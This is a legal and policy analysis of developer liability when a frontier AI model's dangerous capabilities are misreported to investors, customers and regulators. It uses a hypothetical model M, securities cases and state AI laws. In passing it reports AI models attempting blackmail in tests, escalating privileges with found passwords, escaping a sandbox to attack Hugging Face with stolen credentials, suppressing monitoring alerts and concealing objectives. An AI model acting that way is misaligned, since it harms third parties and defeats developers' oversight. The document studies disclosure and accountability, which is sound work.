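A serious incident at another company could hurt Anthropic too. KSAT's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that any frontier AI incident could bring "sweeping regulatory responses". Anthropic also courts business customers by emphasising safety, so it could lose some of them if it turned out to have misrepresented a model's dangers, even if nobody had misused the model.

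A capability threshold ties a model's test results more directly to the developer's finances. For M, a score of 57% could mean a delayed release, more security spending and restrictions on who may buy the model. An investor who reads "below the threshold" will assume that the developer faces none of these consequences for now.

The direct damage from a disaster may matter little to a developer's value. At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, counting only shares already issued. SB 53's threshold for catastrophic property damage is $1 billion, less than a tenth of 1% of that. A claimant would probably do better to emphasise how regulators and customers would react to a disaster than the cost of the damage.

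The developer could also argue that investors would welcome the ability it denied its model had. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its success depends largely on developing the best frontier models. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz) describes AI that improves AI as the company's core business plan. For such a company, a model that falls below a threshold for automating AI research is commercially disappointing. News that M had scored 57% on hacking might even raise the share price, in which case investors who kept their shares would have no loss to claim.

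### Opinions after *Omnicare*

Developers often phrase claims that a model cannot do something as judgements, as Anthropic did for Mythos 5.1. The leading case on statements of opinion is *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2015.

Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing homes. It wrote in the registration statement for a share offering that it believed its contracts with drug companies were legal. The federal government later sued Omnicare, alleging that it had taken kickbacks from drug companies. Pension funds that had bought shares sued under section 11. They claimed that Omnicare's belief was wrong and that it had lacked reasonable grounds for it, but not that it had lied about holding the belief.

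The Court held that a sincere opinion isn't an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. But a speaker who states an opinion always asserts at least one fact, that they hold it. If the executives who approved the sentence "we judge M to be below our threshold" privately thought M was above it, the sentence is false.

An opinion can also contain other factual claims. The statement "Because we tested M with the best available tools, we judge it to be below our threshold" includes a factual claim about the tools. If the testers used inferior tools, the developer has made an untrue statement of fact, even if it sincerely believes its conclusion.

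The third way to mislead is by omission. Investors expect an opinion in a registration statement to rest on some suitable inquiry and to fit the information the company has. An opinion that doesn't meet those expectations can mislead them even if it is worded as "we believe." The Court gave the example of a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the federal government disagrees.

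The Court set limits on this liability. Investors understand that companies weigh conflicting evidence, so a company needn't disclose, for example, that one junior lawyer had doubts when six senior colleagues approved. Hedges, disclaimers and industry customs all affect what a reasonable investor would infer. An investor who sues must also identify particular facts about what the company did or knew, which the Court called "no small task". It sent the case back for the lower courts to apply this test.

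*Omnicare* was a section 11 case, but federal appeals courts in New York and California have since applied its reasoning about omissions to Rule 10b-5. In the New York case, *Tongue v. Sanofi* (2016), the drug company Sanofi had expressed optimism about getting a drug approved but had not revealed that US regulators had repeatedly criticised its trial design. The court found no misleading omission because the investors were sophisticated and knew the trial design, and the regulators' preference for a different one was public.

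That decision could make it harder to sue over disputed test methods, because a developer that describes its elicitation openly can argue that professional investors were able to judge the method's weaknesses.

### Silence, warnings and promises

A developer that says nothing about a danger is safer under Rule 10b-5 than one that discloses only part of it. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a Macquarie subsidiary stored fuel oil, and an international limit on sulphur in shipping fuel threatened demand. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit, and its share price fell by about 41% when it later announced that storage contracts had declined. Investors argued that SEC rules required Macquarie to disclose the threat, and that breaking those rules amounted to fraud. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that "pure omissions are not actionable" under the part of Rule 10b-5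 that covers misleading statements.

If M's developer publishes no hacking results and makes no claim about hacking, leaving out the 57% is a pure omission. If the developer publishes the 38%, leaving out the 57% can make that number a half-truth. Silence is riskier under Section 11, which also covers the omission of facts that SEC rules require in a registration statement. Those rules require companies to discuss the material factors that make an investment risky.

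In 1995 Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as forecasts and plans. It protects a listed company from private suits if the company labels the statement as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiff can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. "We expect our next model to stay below the threshold" might qualify, but "M is below the threshold" doesn't, because it is about the present. The safe harbour also excludes IPOs and companies that don't yet file public reports, so Anthropic couldn't use it for its S-1 and OpenAI can't use it now. Courts have developed a similar doctrine for forecasts that come with specific warnings, but it doesn't protect statements of present fact either.

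A risk warning can mislead if a company presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. A federal appeals court in California applied that rule in 2023 to Facebook's warnings about misuse of users' data. The Supreme Court took the case and then dismissed it without deciding the question.

Press accounts differ on how Anthropic's S-1 describes blackmail-like behaviour. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans* reports that the company presented it as a concern about future systems. Mills reports that the company acknowledged that AI models, including its own, have already shown such behaviour. If only the first account were right, the wording would be risky, because Anthropic's models had already attempted blackmail in tests. But Anthropic published those tests in 2025, so it would be hard to argue that it had hidden the behaviour from the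 market.

Courts also dismiss claims over praise so vague that no reasonable investor would rely on it. On the day of Anthropic's listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe. He gave no test or deadline, so an investor would struggle to prove he had broken the promise. A court could much more easily judge whether a developer had broken a promise to delay any model scoring over 50% on a specified test.

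### Cases A, B and C for investors

Suppose M's developer sells shares to the public and writes "we judge M to be below our cyber threshold" in both its system card and its registration statement.

In Case B, the investor has a good claim under *Omnicare*. The developer's run with better tools scored 57%, above its own 50% threshold, and an investor would assume that it had no such result. The developer could argue that this run is like the junior lawyer's doubts in *Omnicare*, which an issuer need not disclose. That argument might work if several other strong runs scored well under 50%, or if staff had recorded a fault in the run at the time. It is weak if the developer was choosing between one weak test and one strong one.

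A developer may not be able to ignore a single result just because it is statistically weak. *Matrixx v. Siracusano* (2011) concerned reports that a cold remedy had damaged people's sense of smell. The Supreme Court refused to treat the reports as immaterial just because they were not statistically significant.

Under Rule 10b-5, Case B depends on who knew about the 57% figure. If the executives who approved the system card had seen it, that is strong evidence of scienter. If only the engineers had seen it, scienter is harder to prove, because courts usually look for at least one responsible person with guilty knowledge and are reluctant to add up what different employees knew. Section 11 avoids this difficulty because the company's state of mind doesn't matter.

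The two routes differ more in Case A. A Rule 10b-5 claim would probably fail because the developer believed what it said and disclosed its testing in the system card. Carelessness in testing isn't scienter unless it is so extreme that the danger of misleading investors was obvious. A section 11 claim is more promising if the registration statement contained only the conclusion. Investors would assume that the developer had made a serious effort at elicitation, just as they would assume that a company had taken legal advice before calling its contracts lawful. The developer would reply that the details were public in the system card, and *Sanofi* gives that reply some support. The SEC could also argue that the developer was negligent under section 17(a).

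Case A is also weak in practice because nobody knows whether M was above 50%, so it is unclear what news would lower the share price and cause a loss.

In Case C, the developer's wording could decide a section 11 claim. "We judge M to be below our threshold" was sincere and rested on thorough work, so *Omnicare* protects it even though outsiders later got 61%. If the developer had instead written "M cannot score above 50%", a court could treat this as a statement of fact that was untrue when made, and the company would then be liable despite its careful testing. Neither version would violate Rule 10b-5, because nobody acted with scienter.

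*Omnicare* wouldn't protect a later quarterly report that repeated the judgement without mentioning the 61%.

### What the SEC has pursued

Most of the SEC's AI cases have concerned companies that overstated their AI capabilities, which lawyers call "AI washing". In March 2024 the agency settled with Delphia, an investment adviser based in Toronto, which had told clients and the public that it used AI and their personal data to choose investments, though it had no such system. Delphia admitted this to SEC examiners in 2021 but kept making misleading claims. It paid a $225,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

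Delphia broke rules for investment advisers, but Rule 10b-5 prohibits the same kind of lie by a start-up. In 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a privately held shopping-app company, of raising more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases when people in the Philippines and elsewhere did most of the work.

The same legal rules apply when a company understates what its model can do, but the proof is harder. Investigators could check whether Delphia had built its system, but confirming that software exists wouldn't show what M can do. For that, they would need evidence of what the developer's own tests found, and a cybersecurity case is more useful on this point than the AI cases.

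SolarWinds sold software that thousands of companies and government agencies used to manage their networks. In 2020 it emerged that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates. SolarWinds had posted a "Security Statement" on its website, mainly for customers, saying it used strong passwords and tightly controlled access to its systems. The SEC sued the company and its head of security in 2023, citing internal messages and presentations in which staff described serious weaknesses in both areas.

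In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case, including claims over the company's risk warnings and over general boasts in blog posts, podcasts and press releases, which he considered too vague. He allowed the fraud claim over the Security Statement to continue because investors could also read that page and the SEC had plausibly alleged that insiders knew it was wrong.

Case B is fairly similar. A company published a reassuring technical document for one audience, its own staff had evidence that contradicted the document, and investors, or the SEC on their behalf, sued. The ruling applies even better to a company's claim that "we followed our framework", since a company can check its own conduct more easily than the limits of a model.

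The SolarWinds ruling is a weak precedent, though, because the judge decided only that the SEC's allegations were sufficient for the case to proceed, and no trial followed. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, saying that doing so didn't necessarily reflect its position on other cases. SolarWinds paid the agency nothing, but it had earlier agreed to pay $26 million to settle a separate shareholder suit.

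### What developers have told investors so far

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its S-1 on 1 June and released the public version on 26 October. Risk factors took up 93 of its 335 pages. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing and 50,400 in the filing by Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company.

Several of these warnings are relevant to claims that a model cannot do something. Anthropic wrote that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline as a result. The CBS News article *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports a further warning that new models could arrive too quickly for the company to evaluate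 them properly.

Anthropic's warnings about the limits of its testing should lead an investor to put less trust in any company statement that a model is below a threshold, which helps Anthropic under *Omnicare*. But the warnings wouldn't excuse hiding a specific bad result, because "we may miss some capabilities" doesn't disclose that testers have already found one that was missed.

Anthropic also offered reassurance, writing that it has strict guardrails and trusted-access programmes designed to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, then collected more credentials and changed settings. Anthropic said it found no evidence that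 the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to evade oversight.

That last statement is close to an inability claim, though it concerns what the models tried to do. It would be false if Anthropic had such evidence. Under *Omnicare*'s reasoning, it could also mislead investors if the company had barely looked, because they would assume it had investigated properly. Nothing public suggests that either is true.

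Anthropic told investors in its S-1 that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. Readers of the Mythos 5.2 system card would not have gathered this, but an investor who had the S-1 would have little basis for complaining of not being told. Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks that the S-1 plays down the danger "quite a lot" and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem. It is difficult to sue over a misleading tone without identifying a particular fact that Anthropic got wrong or left out.

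OpenAI announced its own confidential draft on 8 June but said it had not decided on timing, according to *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026). SmartAsset, citing the Financial Times, reports that Altman has suggested an IPO is unlikely before 2027. Until OpenAI sells shares under a registration statement, investors can't sue it under section 11.

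SpaceX, whose AI business develops Grok, raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and disclosed 38 pages of risk factors. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft warn investors about AI in their annual reports, mostly in general terms. In its report for the 2024 financial year, for example, Microsoft cautioned that training methods may be flawed and that AI output can be illegal or inaccurate. If one of these companies sells bonds under a registration statement that incorporates its annual report, section 11 covers the statements in that report. But Alphabet and Microsoft have large businesses besides AI models, so a doubtful hacking score is less likely to be material to them than to Anthropic.

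Shareholders have started suing over AI, though not over claims that a model can't do something. Apple investors sued in 2025, alleging that the company had exaggerated how soon Siri would get new AI features. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes a suit alleging that Alphabet's directors ignored signs that the company was misleading the public and unlawfully training AI on creative works, images and voiceprints. This is a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company.

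As of early December 2026, no investor was publicly known to have sued over a claim that a frontier model lacked a dangerous capability. Anthropic's shares had been trading for only about two weeks. Its public shareholders have little chance of changing its safety decisions by voting, because the founders control 50.1% of the votes and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors. Shareholders who doubt what the company says about its models can sell their shares or sue.

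## How a misstatement would be discovered, and what could block a case

The log of the 57% run would give a regulator a strong case against M's developer in Case B under almost any of these laws, but a regulator who hasn't seen it has little reason to suspect anything. A regulator might get the log through an employee, a subpoena, an outside tester, an auditor or an accident. Even then, the developer could argue that the First Amendment protects what it said, or that federal law overrides the state law used to bring the case.

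### Employees

The engineers who ran the better test know about it from the start. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* predicts that California will depend on whistleblowers to learn whether companies comply with SB 53.

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a problem, or from using a contract to prevent the report. The text that AGORA reproduces defines a covered employee as one responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have "reasonable cause" to believe that the information reveals a violation of SB 53, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. This standard requires much less than proof, so an engineer who has both the log and the system card should meet it even if the run later turns out to be faulty, though someone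 who only heard a rumour about a high score might not.

The definition excludes many people who could know about a misstatement. It doesn't cover contractors, because they aren't employees, or an engineer who ran M with better tools to help the sales team, because that engineer isn't responsible for safety incidents. In Case B, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to the government, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place, so the exclusion matters less than it seems to. An employee outside the safety team who thinks M is dangerous but can't identify a law that was broken has less protection.

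SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General, to federal authorities and to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't mention journalists or campaign groups. Reports from covered employees are exempt from public-records requests. The Attorney General will publish only anonymised, aggregated information about these reports, once a year from 2027. A customer or investor with a good claim over the 57% run would therefore learn nothing from a whistleblower's report unless the state acted on it.

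Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors at least every quarter, except any who are accused of wrongdoing. Once the directors have read in one of these reports that the system card omits a 57% run, the company can hardly repeat "below the threshold" in good faith, and an investor who later obtains the report has evidence of scienter.

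An employee who wants a reward would do better to go to the SEC than to report under SB 53, which offers none. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in cases where the sanctions exceed $1 million.

A disclosure about Microsoft's testing of GPT-4 shows what an insider can expose. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had recently left OpenAI, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India in 2022 without approval from a safety board that the two companies had set up to review new models. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used GPT-4, but the company confirmed Kokotajlo's account after the article appeared.

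This was a skipped procedure, so it is closer to a false "we followed our framework" than to a hidden test score. Users in India could see Bing behaving oddly, but they couldn't tell from that which model they were using or who had approved it. Kokotajlo had also refused to sign an exit agreement barring him from criticising OpenAI, although he believed that refusing meant giving up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped those terms after the press reported them. SB 53 now prohibits contracts that stop covered employees from going to the authorities, but a developer could still try to stop them from going to a newspaper.

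### Subpoenas and court discovery

The Attorney General can subpoena a company's documents before he sues. His investigation of OpenAI produced the figure of more than 80 losses of control but, by his account, little else that was new.

In Case B, a subpoena for "safety evaluations" could miss a run that engineers had filed under product performance. Like the Commission's requests in the EU, the subpoena should cover every run on the hacking tasks and the messages in which staff discussed what to publish.

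Private claimants have a harder time because they can demand documents only through discovery, the exchange of evidence after someone files a lawsuit. In federal court they must first describe enough facts to make their claim plausible, so a customer who only suspects that a better run exists may lose before seeing any documents. Investors face an even higher barrier. Under a 1995 law, discovery in a private securities case normally stops while the judge considers a motion to dismiss, and the complaint must already contain facts that strongly suggest scienter, so investors' lawyers often look for former employees to interview. The investor in Case B has one of the best legal claims available, but probably can't bring it without a leak, a regulator's findings or an incident.

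Congress may also uncover misstatements. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers in November's elections, and that they and outside groups have signalled that oversight will cover AI companies' disclosure of safety incidents. A committee can subpoena records without suing anyone, and can publish what it gets.

### Outside evaluators

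An outside evaluator could get M above 50% without seeing the developer's log. That result would show the public what M can do, but not what the developer knew when it published, so no one outside the company could tell Case B from Case C.

Evaluators with closer access may learn more, but usually on the developer's terms, as with METR's non-disclosure agreement over GPT-5.6 Sol. They also need the developer's goodwill to get access to the next model, which gives them a reason to be tactful about the current one. Evaluators without special access must use the public version, whose safeguards may block the task. The resulting low score is weak evidence of what the model could do with the safeguards off.

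SB 53 does not help evaluators. Its whistleblower rules protect only employees, and a developer doesn't have to publish a report when it lets an evaluator test a model, because that doesn't count as deploying it. When a large developer does publish a report, it has to summarise outside evaluators' findings only if they were part of an assessment under its framework.

A non-disclosure agreement generally doesn't excuse anyone from answering a valid subpoena. An Attorney General who suspects a hidden result should therefore ask the evaluators as well as the developer.

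### Auditors

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the rules for Illinois's yearly audits, which will begin in 2028. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with technical experts in frontier-model safety. The law firm expects few candidates to qualify at first, since financial auditors often lack technical safety expertise and safety researchers often lack audit experience or independence from the companies.

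The developer may require the auditor to read its records on site, without taking notes or keeping copies. This is a sensible precaution for material about weapons, but it makes a system card of several hundred pages harder to check against the logs it is based on.

In Case B, an auditor who checks only that the system card exists and contains the required summaries will miss the 57%. The auditor must decide whether the developer "substantially complied" with the act and describe any material deviation, so a misleading statement about a capability threshold should appear in the audit report. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The Illinois Attorney General also receives a redacted copy and might need a subpoena to read the redacted text.

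Two California bills, as introduced in 2025, addressed who should check AI companies. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and give the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. SB 813 would let the Attorney General designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would give certified developers some protection against injury lawsuits. As introduced, neither bill would require a developer to open its test logs to an auditor. SB 813 could even help the developer in Case B, if a certifier relied on the 38% and the developer later cited the certificate as evidence that it had taken care.

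Letting a company choose and pay its auditor creates a conflict of interest, even if the fee is fixed. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Utah legislators are considering how to deal with this. At the event it covers, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said legislators must first define what an AI audit would measure and against what standard. His point is sound, because no law yet specifies how hard testers must try to elicit a capability.

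### Incidents

A real attack by M would be the most public way to discover that it could hack. The attack would be poor evidence of what the developer had known, but it would give regulators a reason to ask.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. Yet OpenAI apparently had no duty to report the attack on Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives two reasons: the duty covers only incidents that injure or kill someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

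The statute supports the first reason better than the second. Its definition covers the following:

- access to, changes to or theft of a model's weights without authorisation, if someone dies or is injured
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

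No one is known to have been hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage the company described was far below $1 billion. That leaves deception, the only item with an exception for evaluations. The exception applies when the developer designed the evaluation to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception against the developer. OpenAI was measuring its models' ability to hack, so it isn't obvious that the exception would apply.

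OpenAI's better argument is that its models didn't deceive it in the relevant sense. According to KQED, the models exploited an unknown flaw in a service that fetched software, gained higher privileges and moved between machines until they found one with internet access. They then used stolen credentials to get into Hugging Face. Using the credentials may have deceived Hugging Face, but the statute covers deception of the developer. A court could still decide that agents that secretly get around their restrictions are deceiving the company that imposed them.

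The incident OpenAI disclosed in October, in which agents it used internally suppressed monitoring alerts, seems closer to the statutory definition. The public can't tell whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because incident reports are exempt from records requests. The Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated incident information every year from 2027. It may also pass individual reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

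Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but that the work isn't finished. New York and Illinois shortened the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but they still require a death or injury before a loss of control must be reported. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026, goes further. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists "loss of control" as a reportable incident without mentioning injury, which would probably cover the Hugging Face attack. Senator Maria Cantwell has proposed that developers also report dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Such a rule might have required M's developer to report the 57% figure as soon as it was known.

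### When the experts disagree

If the log is disclosed, the state's expert might say the 57% run was sound, while the developer's expert might say it was contaminated or that the score came from the better tools. Honest specialists could disagree widely, as METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol suggest.

A judge first has to decide which experts may testify. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), federal judges consider whether an expert's method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate and how widely specialists accept it. California's courts also exclude speculative testimony. An expert who reruns M with documented tools has a good chance of being allowed to testify, but a judge may exclude one who says from experience that better elicitation "usually" adds twenty points, because nobody has established an error rate for such estimates.

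Courts have disagreed about what to do when credible experts contradict each other. In *In re GNC* (2015), a case about joint-pain supplements, a federal appeals court in Virginia held that buyers who call a scientific claim false must allege that all reasonable experts in the field agree that it is false. The federal appeals court for California was much more favorable to buyers in *Sonner v. Schwabe* (2018), a case about a ginkgo product. It held that a company can't win before trial merely by producing an expert and some studies that support its claim. If the buyer has credible contrary evidence, the court has to weigh both sides' evidence at trial.

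The most useful precedent for developers is *ONY v. Cornerstone* (2013), a dispute between two makers of a drug for premature babies. One had sponsored a journal article that favoured its product. The federal appeals court in New York refused to treat the article's conclusions as false advertising, because scientists legitimately disagreed about the subject and nobody claimed that the data behind the conclusions was made up. A developer in Case A could argue that its system card deserves the same treatment, since the card described the tests accurately and readers could judge them. But a system card doesn't go through a journal's peer review, and a sentence on a sales page is even less like a scientific article. The argument is weak in Case B, where readers had no chance to judge the most important result.

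Expert disagreement can help or hurt the developer, depending on what the claimant must prove. It helps when the question is whether M was below 50%, because the claimant usually has the burden of proof. It may hurt when the developer needed a reasonable basis for an unqualified claim, since a company that knew specialists were divided should have told readers so or claimed less.

Records from before the dispute, such as staff notes on why they left out the 57% run, will probably count for more than either side's paid witness.

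### The free-speech defence

The First Amendment gives a developer little protection for a misleading advertisement. Since *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court has protected commercial speech only if it is truthful and concerns lawful activity. In *POM Wonderful v. FTC* (2015), a juice company argued that its health claims were part of a scientific debate, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FTC's finding of deception. The company had publicised favourable studies without mentioning later ones that failed to confirm them. Publishing the 38% without the 57% would be a similar omission.

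SB 53 is more exposed to a First Amendment challenge, because its ban isn't limited to commercial speech. It also covers what a chief executive says about catastrophic risk at an AI policy conference. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals and rejected the idea that false statements as a class fall outside the First Amendment. The justices distinguished laws against fraud and lying to government officials, where the lie causes some recognised harm. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on the statement or was harmed by it.

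It therefore matters whether a system card is commercial speech, and under the FTC's factors it is a borderline case. The developer would stress that a risk assessment proposes no sale and discusses a question of great public interest. The state probably still has the better argument about a system card for a model on sale, but the developer has the better argument about the conference speech.

If a court treated the statement as political or scientific speech, it might not uphold a penalty for mere carelessness. In defamation law, for comparison, a public official who sues over a false statement must show that the speaker knew it was false or was reckless about the truth. A court could uphold SB 53's ban by reading a similar requirement into it for such speech. The developer in Case A would then probably avoid a penalty, but the one in Case B might not, depending on who had seen the log.

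SB 53 also forces large developers to publish their risk assessments, which raises a separate problem of compelled speech. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the federal appeals court for California considered a state law that made social media companies report whether and how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The court held that the reports weren't commercial speech and that the requirement was probably unconstitutional. California agreed the next year not to enforce that part of the law. In *NetChoice v. Bonta*, also from 2024, the same court blocked a requirement that online businesses assess the risk of children seeing harmful material on their services.

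A developer could say that SB 53 makes the same mistake by requiring it to give its opinion on a controversial subject. The state could reply that those laws concerned what companies thought of other people's lawful speech, whereas SB 53 concerns what a company's own product can do. This reply is stronger than pointing out that developers set their own thresholds, which isn't enough because X could write its own definitions too. States have long required sellers to disclose hazards. Under *Zauderer* (1985), the government may require companies to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about a product or service if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. M's 38% fits that description quite well, and better than "M poses no catastrophic risk" does.

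Later rulings have gone both ways. In November 2025, while considering an appeal, the same appeals court blocked a California law requiring large companies to publish reports on their financial risks from climate change. The following month, xAI sued over a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing among other things that it compelled speech, but a federal judge declined in March 2026 to suspend the law. That ruling gives SB 53 only limited support, because summarizing training data is more like listing ingredients than forecasting a catastrophe.

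If a developer persuaded a court to strike down SB 53's duty to publish, the ban on misleading statements could still apply to anything the developer chose to publish, because the act has a clause that preserves the rest of it if one part is struck down. But the developer could then lawfully publish much less, leaving regulators fewer claims to compare with the test logs.

### The federal preemption defence

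Federal law can displace state law, which is called preemption. President Trump has tried to use preemption against state AI laws since 11 December 2025, when he signed Executive Order 14365. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

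An executive order can't repeal a state statute. The task force has to persuade a court that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, and Congress has passed no general law on what developers may say about catastrophic risk. *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) weakens the argument that California is regulating the whole country's commerce. In that case, the Supreme Court upheld California's rules on pork even though farmers in other states bore most of the cost.

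The Justice Department and xAI both sued over Colorado's AI Act, but Colorado replaced the act in May 2026 before any court ruled. Broadband Breakfast's late-November account of the year's preemption efforts mentions no suit against SB 53.

The White House asked Congress in March 2026 to override state AI laws it considers too burdensome, according to AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have put a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies develop AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that the draft spared laws of general applicability but could have displaced all three state frontier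 laws.

The same two legislators introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office wrote that the clause was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois.

A developer could argue that California's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk is a transparency obligation, so the bill would eliminate it. The Attorney General could answer that a duty not to mislead people is hardly new. The developer's reading fits the sponsors' stated aim better. Their summary describes a ban on material misrepresentations in independent verifiers' reports, but no equivalent for developers' own public statements. If the bill has the same gap, California could lose its special rule on inability claims without getting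 a federal one. However, annual audits and continuous access for verifiers at the largest developers would make someone much more likely to find the 57% run.

Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she released an outline under which the federal act would be a floor, and more protective state laws would survive. She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say that Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes.

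| Federal measure | Status in early December 2026 | SB 53's ban on misleading statements | General consumer law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14365 | Signed | Stays in force unless a court rules against it | Unaffected |
| FTC's draft policy statement | Proposed | At risk only if it conflicts with federal law | Unlikely to conflict |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Could go | Stays |
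| FRONTIER Act, July version | Introduced | Probably goes | Stays |
| FRONTIER Act, November outline | Full text not released | Stays if more protective than the federal rule | No sign of a change |

None of these measures would clearly displace the Unfair Competition Law, the statute California used against OpenAI. But a claimant can base a suit under that law's "unlawful" branch on a violation of SB 53 only if SB 53 is valid. If Congress displaced SB 53, the claimant would instead have to prove ordinary deception, including that the statement was likely to mislead customers.

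Industry's best argument for preemption is that a developer trains one model and publishes one system card for the whole country. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) promises a uniform standard to prevent a "patchwork". Schruers adds that conflicting rules cost small businesses the most. This argument is reasonable for rules on audits or deadlines, which differ between states. It is much less persuasive for misleading statements, because all three states have the same rule and a developer can comply with it by making the same truthful statement in each.

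Defenders of the state laws point out that Congress still hasn't passed anything to replace them. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the panel Keith reports on that three years is "a lifetime in AI". He would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government, so even he might accept a federal rule in place of SB 53. His own frontier AI bill died in Utah's Senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

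Neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler, a privacy advocate on the same panel, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year. Schruers expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be. For now, if M's claimants sue a developer under SB 53, the developer can raise preemption, but it has no federal statute on catastrophic risk to cite.

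## Whether the penalties would change what developers say

A developer that cares only about money will avoid a misleading inability claim if it expects the claim to cost more than it earns. The economist Gary Becker set out this way of thinking about punishment in 1968. In this setting, a penalty deters the claim when:

chance of discovery × chance of losing once discovered × penalty > gain from the claim

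Outsiders can't observe the gain, so any figure for it is an assumption. Suppose that writing "below the threshold" lets M's developer launch a month earlier than it could with stronger safeguards, and that the extra month adds $50 million in profit.

### Twenty-six minutes of income

Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year. The penalty for violating California's SB 53, set in *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, is at most $1 million per violation, which this developer takes in every 26 minutes. The maximum EU fine, 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

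The table assumes a 5% chance that someone finds the 57% run and the developer then loses. That could mean a 10% chance of discovery and a 50% chance of losing once the run is found.

| Maximum penalty | Share of a year's revenue | Expected cost at 5% | Joint chance needed to outweigh a $50 million gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, one violation: $1 million | 26 minutes | $50,000 | Not enough even at 100% |
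| SB 53, three violations: $3 million | 79 minutes | $150,000 | Not enough even at 100% |
| EU AI Act: $600 million | 11 days | $30 million | 8.3% |

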